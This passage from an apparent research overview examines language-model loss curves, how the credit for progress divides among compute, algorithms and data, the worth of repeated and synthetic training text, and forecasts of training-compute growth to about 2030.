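Loss is more informative among models that have all had heavy reinforcement learning. Anthropic's AECI scores rise as loss falls, from 169.9 for Fable 5 (loss 0.250) to 174.6 for Fable 5.1 (0.248), 177.4 for Opus 5.5 (0.243), 179.4 for Fable 5.2 (0.237) and 186.3 for the unreleased November model (0.225). The relation is still loose, since an unreleased model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. Anthropic was presumably also improving the later stages of training, so some of the rise would have happened without a lower loss.

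The loss also depends on choices that hardly affect the finished model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, extra training objectives, and a mismatch between the formats of the test and the training text. In warmup-stable-decay runs, for instance, the loss drops sharply when the learning rate falls at the end. A company that changed its learning rate schedule between two models could therefore shift its loss curve without changing what customers received.

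Pachocki proposed that developers adopt shared limits on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that a limit on loss alone would be easy to evade and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

### Why the capability index has no matching break

OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast in February 2026, but METR found no comparable break in ECI, an index of capabilities. By nostalgebraist's reading, the index sped up earlier, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. OpenAI's capabilities therefore accelerated while its loss was flat, and kept improving at roughly the same pace when its loss began to fall faster.

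Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a research note of 5 December in which METR offered a possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. The explanation is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures a model one token at a time, while a benchmark score also depends on how much the model gains from writing a long answer. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that such notes get less review than its full reports.

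As a made-up example, suppose that better use of long reasoning added 12 points to the index in 2025 and 5 in 2026, while better prediction added 2 points in 2025 and 9 in 2026. The index would gain 14 points in both years, even though most of the gain came from reasoning in 2025 and from prediction in 2026, when the loss fell several times as fast.

The first half of this explanation has good support. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months of 2024, models began to produce reasoning tokens, and developers used more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. None of these changes would show up in pretraining loss. The second half holds only if the gains from long reasoning slowed in 2026, as Ord had predicted for reinforcement learning, and nobody has measured that directly.

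A useful test would be to score the same models on questions they must answer without writing any reasoning. If METR's hypothesis is right, those scores should rise faster in 2026. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has reported something close to this, with its models able to do more tasks without written reasoning as the loss falls.

A more mundane explanation is that equal falls in loss, such as from 0.90 to 0.85 and from 0.80 to 0.75, may not correspond to equal gains in ECI points, so a straight line on one chart can be a curve on the other. But Pachocki's argument about the entropy of text implies that the later fall should bring the larger gain, which would make the missing break harder to explain.

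### What the flat stretch says about gradient descent

In late 2025, someone who had seen OpenAI's loss curve could have made a good case that training had reached its limit. Apart from one expensive model, the loss had barely changed for almost three years, much as it would if gradient descent could not find solutions with a lower loss.

The fall to 0.761 rules out the idea that gradient descent imposes a floor near 0.90 on every network. Pachocki describes the same basic process throughout, in which a network learns to predict a large body of text, and he reports no replacement for gradient descent. The loss more likely stayed near 0.90 because training compute had grown little. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total training compute per model had only about doubled since GPT-4, and part of that went to reinforcement learning, so the scaling laws would not have predicted much of a fall.

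The curves, like the earlier scaling laws, cannot show whether each run stopped somewhat above the lowest loss its network could reach. They also don't show that larger networks caused the fall in loss. OpenAI published no parameter counts, token counts or compute for these models, and Anthropic's figures suggest that a developer can lower its loss a good deal without an enormous training run. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the models from GPT-5.3 onwards lay on the line through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scale would be enough to explain their losses. If they lay well below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or better data.

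## What the gains came from and how far forecasters expect them to run

Researchers have tried to work out how much of the improvement in older and smaller models, whose sizes and training texts are public, came from larger training runs and how much came from better methods and data. They usually express the gain from a better method or better data as the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss. A method that needs half the compute has a gain of two.

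### Three attempts to divide the credit

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and an older standard collection of text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and tokens become more effective each year:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

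Y is the year of release, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two rates add to give the rate for compute. If parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and tokens every 12 months (made-up figures), the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, by the fitted estimate, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that amounts to a reduction of about 22,000-fold. The compute actually used grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale it supplied almost 60% of the combined gain. In a second calculation, which divided up the improvement in perplexity, larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95% of it and better algorithms for 5 to 40%.

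The 22,000-fold saving comes from extending the yearly rate, and no pair of models in the data shows a saving close to that. New methods also tended to arrive with bigger budgets, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the fit counts gains from better training text as gains from better algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho has since conceded a further problem, which is that the fit assumes all developers are equally good at any given date. Dropping that assumption might reduce the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

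Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving by removing modern components from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most components saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs (the recurrent networks that transformers replaced), saved a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers raised the total to only about 76.

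They attribute most of the gap to methods that help more at larger scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gives a factor of 352. Replacing Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size with Chinchilla's contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The product is about 3,400, and the first two factors, which depend on scale, make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

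The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation requires the trend to hold over another factor of 100,000 in compute. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

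They ran no experiments on data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data, but he presented this as a judgement from experience. Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest text is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest is UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful pages from a much larger crawl.

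Because the models were trained on different text, Patel and Han compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were nearly independent, so they multiply to a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. Data accounts for about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' halving time implies a factor of 2.7 per year.

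At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters. GPT-4.5 probably used about 20 million times as much compute. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity to waste, so it benefits a lot from careful filtering, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Their comparison also begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, the change that matters most in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Much research on models has aimed to keep very large runs stable and affordable, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot measure those gains.

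### Why "compute or ideas" has no single answer

Suppose a company can train with an old or a new method, on a small or a large computer, and gets these losses (all made up):

| | Small computer | Large computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| New method | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The company's loss falls by 2.0 when it moves from the old method on the small computer to the new method on the large one. If it buys the large computer first, the computer lowers the loss by 1.0 and the method lowers it by another 1.0. If it adopts the new method first, the method lowers the loss by only 0.1 and the computer lowers it by 1.9. The method's share of the improvement is half or a twentieth, depending on which change comes first.

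Ho and colleagues' second calculation deals with this by averaging over the possible orders, a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. It gives the method 0.55 of the 2.0, or about 28%. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it does not predict what happens if one ingredient is missing. The company would have gained 0.1 without the large computer and 1.0 without the new method.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a mixture-of-experts transformer has a constant twofold efficiency advantage over an ordinary transformer, while its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because developers keep training larger models. Measured against an LSTM, algorithmic progress could therefore appear rapid even in years when nobody invented anything new.

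The size of this distortion in a forecast depends on the time between measurements. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. Crediting the method with the full factor of 4 would be misleading if compute were about to stop growing. But Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, so compute grows little between measurements. The distortion is small even in another invented example with a year between two models, where the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3 at the new model's compute budget and 2.5 at the old one's.

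It seems fair to call scale the dominant cause of the gains up to 2023. Ho and colleagues estimate that compute contributed the largest share, and according to Gundlach and colleagues, most of the gain from better methods would not have appeared without it. The case is weaker for the years since. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that better methods and data, including training after pretraining, were reducing the compute needed by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP also weakens the case for scale.

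Some of that saving is compute that was left out of the count. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

### Predicting benchmark scores from compute

A forecaster usually wants to know what a model will be able to do rather than its loss. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how well pretraining compute predicts scores on six benchmarks, using about 5,000 existing results for open models and more than 2,000 new ones. Models built with the same pretraining compute can score very differently, because developers train them differently afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not predict the average. They estimated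 a level that only the best 2% of models at a given compute exceed, using an S-shaped curve:

q(C) = y₀ + S / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

At 10²⁴ FLOP, this level is 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following; 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. If the relation is stable, 2% of the newer models should score above the curve. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. The clearest exception was MATH, where newer models, mostly those with the most compute, kept scoring above the old curve.

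This test is fairly lenient, because most of the periods were three months long and a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The new evaluations, which include models released up to March 2026, provide better evidence. Outside mathematics, a curve fitted to the older models still lay above nearly all of the newer models.

The exception for mathematics is large. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the hard MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% over the period covered by the data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Newer models of this size have probably trained on more text, so part of each increase is due to compute. Base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH, so training after pretraining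 improves mathematics much more than knowledge. Pretraining compute is thus a decent guide to how much a model can know, but a poor one to how well it can solve problems that developers train it to solve.

### What repeated text is worth

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. When a developer runs out of new text, it can train on the same text again or have a model rewrite it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured what those extra tokens are worth. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on D new tokens and D′ repeated or paraphrased ones, and fitted

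L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

where η is the value of an extra token compared with a new one. If η is 1, repeating is as good as new text, and if it is 0, repeating is useless. It falls as the repetition goes on:

η = (R/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R)), with r = D′/D

R is a ceiling. However often a model rereads its text, the repetition is never worth more than R times the original amount. The ceiling drops for larger models and for models that already have plenty of text per parameter:

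R = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, the fitted constants are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. A model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion new tokens then has a ceiling of about 4, which gives these values:

| Passes over the text | Repeated tokens | Worth in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 billion | 10.6 billion |
| 4 | 36 billion | 25 billion |
| 16 | 180 billion | 47 billion |
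| Unlimited | Unlimited | 48 billion |

The second pass over the data is almost as good as new text, but all the passes after the sixteenth together add only about as much as a billion new tokens. With the fitted β of 0.435, unlimited repetition would halve the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and the same ratio of text to parameters, the constants imply that repetition can be worth at most 57% extra text. But such a model is over 100 times as large as any that Qin and colleagues trained, and the formula does not extrapolate very precisely. When they fitted it to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of larger ones, the typical error was about 8%, which is bigger than most differences that matter to developers.

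In this formula, repetition can be useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that rereads a small text too often gets worse at predicting new text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, allow for this by separating the number of different tokens, D, from the total number read, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The last term of h represents overfitting, and it grows with the size of the model unless the amount of unique text grows too. Any fixed collection of text therefore has a best model size, and a larger model does worse even with unlimited compute. The formula predicted the loss better than five other formulas, including Chinchilla's, in 16 of 18 tests on runs or datasets larger than those used to fit it. It predicts the lowest loss during a run, so it assumes that the developer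 stops training at that point.

### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion training tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and repetition. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes 0.3 × D² FLOP, so using all 300 trillion would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4. Many developers use far more text per parameter, though, and at 200 tokens per parameter, 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to use all the text.

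Synthetic text, written by models, could extend the supply, but the evidence on how far is mixed. Qin and colleagues had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document in formats such as tables or questions and answers. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on these paraphrases worked better than repeating the original text for models below about 50 million parameters, and worse for models above about 190 million. Extrapolating, they expect that paraphrases won't help models with 7 billion or more parameters that already have plenty of text.

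Other experiments that they cite are more encouraging. In one, rewriting web pages in a more structured style made pretraining about three times as fast, and in another, a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times as fast. These results may not conflict with the less encouraging ones, because a model can learn faster without ending up better. A paraphrase also adds little to the original. Models can also write new material, such as solutions that a program has checked, but Qin and colleagues did not test this. Patel and Han consider synthetic data the crucial open question, because better data has driven so much of the progress in pretraining and nobody is producing another internet's worth of text.

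### How far compute can grow

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. Public evidence suggests that recent growth has been slower. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, which works out to about fourfold growth a year. Developers may have trained larger models since then without disclosing the compute.

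Nesov instead starts from the hardware, estimating in *Slowdown After 2028* that the largest training systems could support a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, 3 × 10²⁶ in 2024 and 4 × 10²⁷ in 2026. The raw speed of these systems grew by about 3.55 times a year. In late 2025, he expected pretraining compute to grow another 100 to 400 times over that of the best models then deployed, reaching this level in models trained in about 2029 to 2031. After that, he thinks, it will grow barely faster than chips improve. He expected that even a collapse in investment would reduce the final figure by at most a factor of about three, because companies such as Google could pay for such systems from ordinary revenue.

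Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly finds it feasible for existing trends to continue until 2030, and names investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, which is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and at the top of Nesov's range. Miller's *The Future of AI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI also expects companies to use more compute to run models than to develop them by 2030, which would leave a smaller share for training.

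Money may be the tightest limit. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing $150 billion in 2030. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

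So far, the leading companies have increased their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years, and after that their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. To keep quadrupling their compute from there, companies would have to more than double that spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

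Growth in the world's total AI compute is already slowing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute will fall from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

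Power and construction add delays. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives four to five years for Meta's larger Hyperion site. Developers have also increased compute by training for longer, but a run that takes too long is out of date before it ends. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs will stop getting longer around March 2029, and that training compute would then grow 3.2 times a year instead of 4.8.

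The date depends heavily on which of these rates holds. A hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years if growth is fivefold a year and 5.8 years if it is 2.2-fold, and it would take over 20 years at 1.25-fold.

### What another 100 to 400 times would do

With the refitted Chinchilla constants and the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, the part of the loss above the entropy of text falls as C^(−0.178), where C is training compute. At 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly where Nesov places the best models of late 2025, the predicted loss is 1.868, of which 0.051 is above the entropy and therefore removable. With 100 times the compute, the predicted loss is 1.840, and with 400 times, it is 1.835.

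So the largest build-out that forecasters expect would reduce the loss by less than 2%, but that would be 56 to 66% of the loss that can still be removed. The absolute fall would be about 0.03, close to the gap the same formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored almost eight points higher on MMLU. These figures also assume enough new text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the hundredfold run would need about 320 trillion tokens, slightly more than the estimated stock, and the 400-fold run would need twice as many. If synthetic text were a poor substitute, the real losses would be higher.

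Even an exact forecast of the loss would leave a wide range of possible abilities. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but were 22 points apart on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and on hard mathematics, models of a fixed size went from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly every one. Better methods and data would also keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. If they halved it every year for five years, the effect would be the same as multiplying compute by 32, on top of the build-out. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold saving each year, the multiple would be 100,000, far more than from the build-out itself, although some of those savings might only appear in the larger runs that the build-out makes possible.
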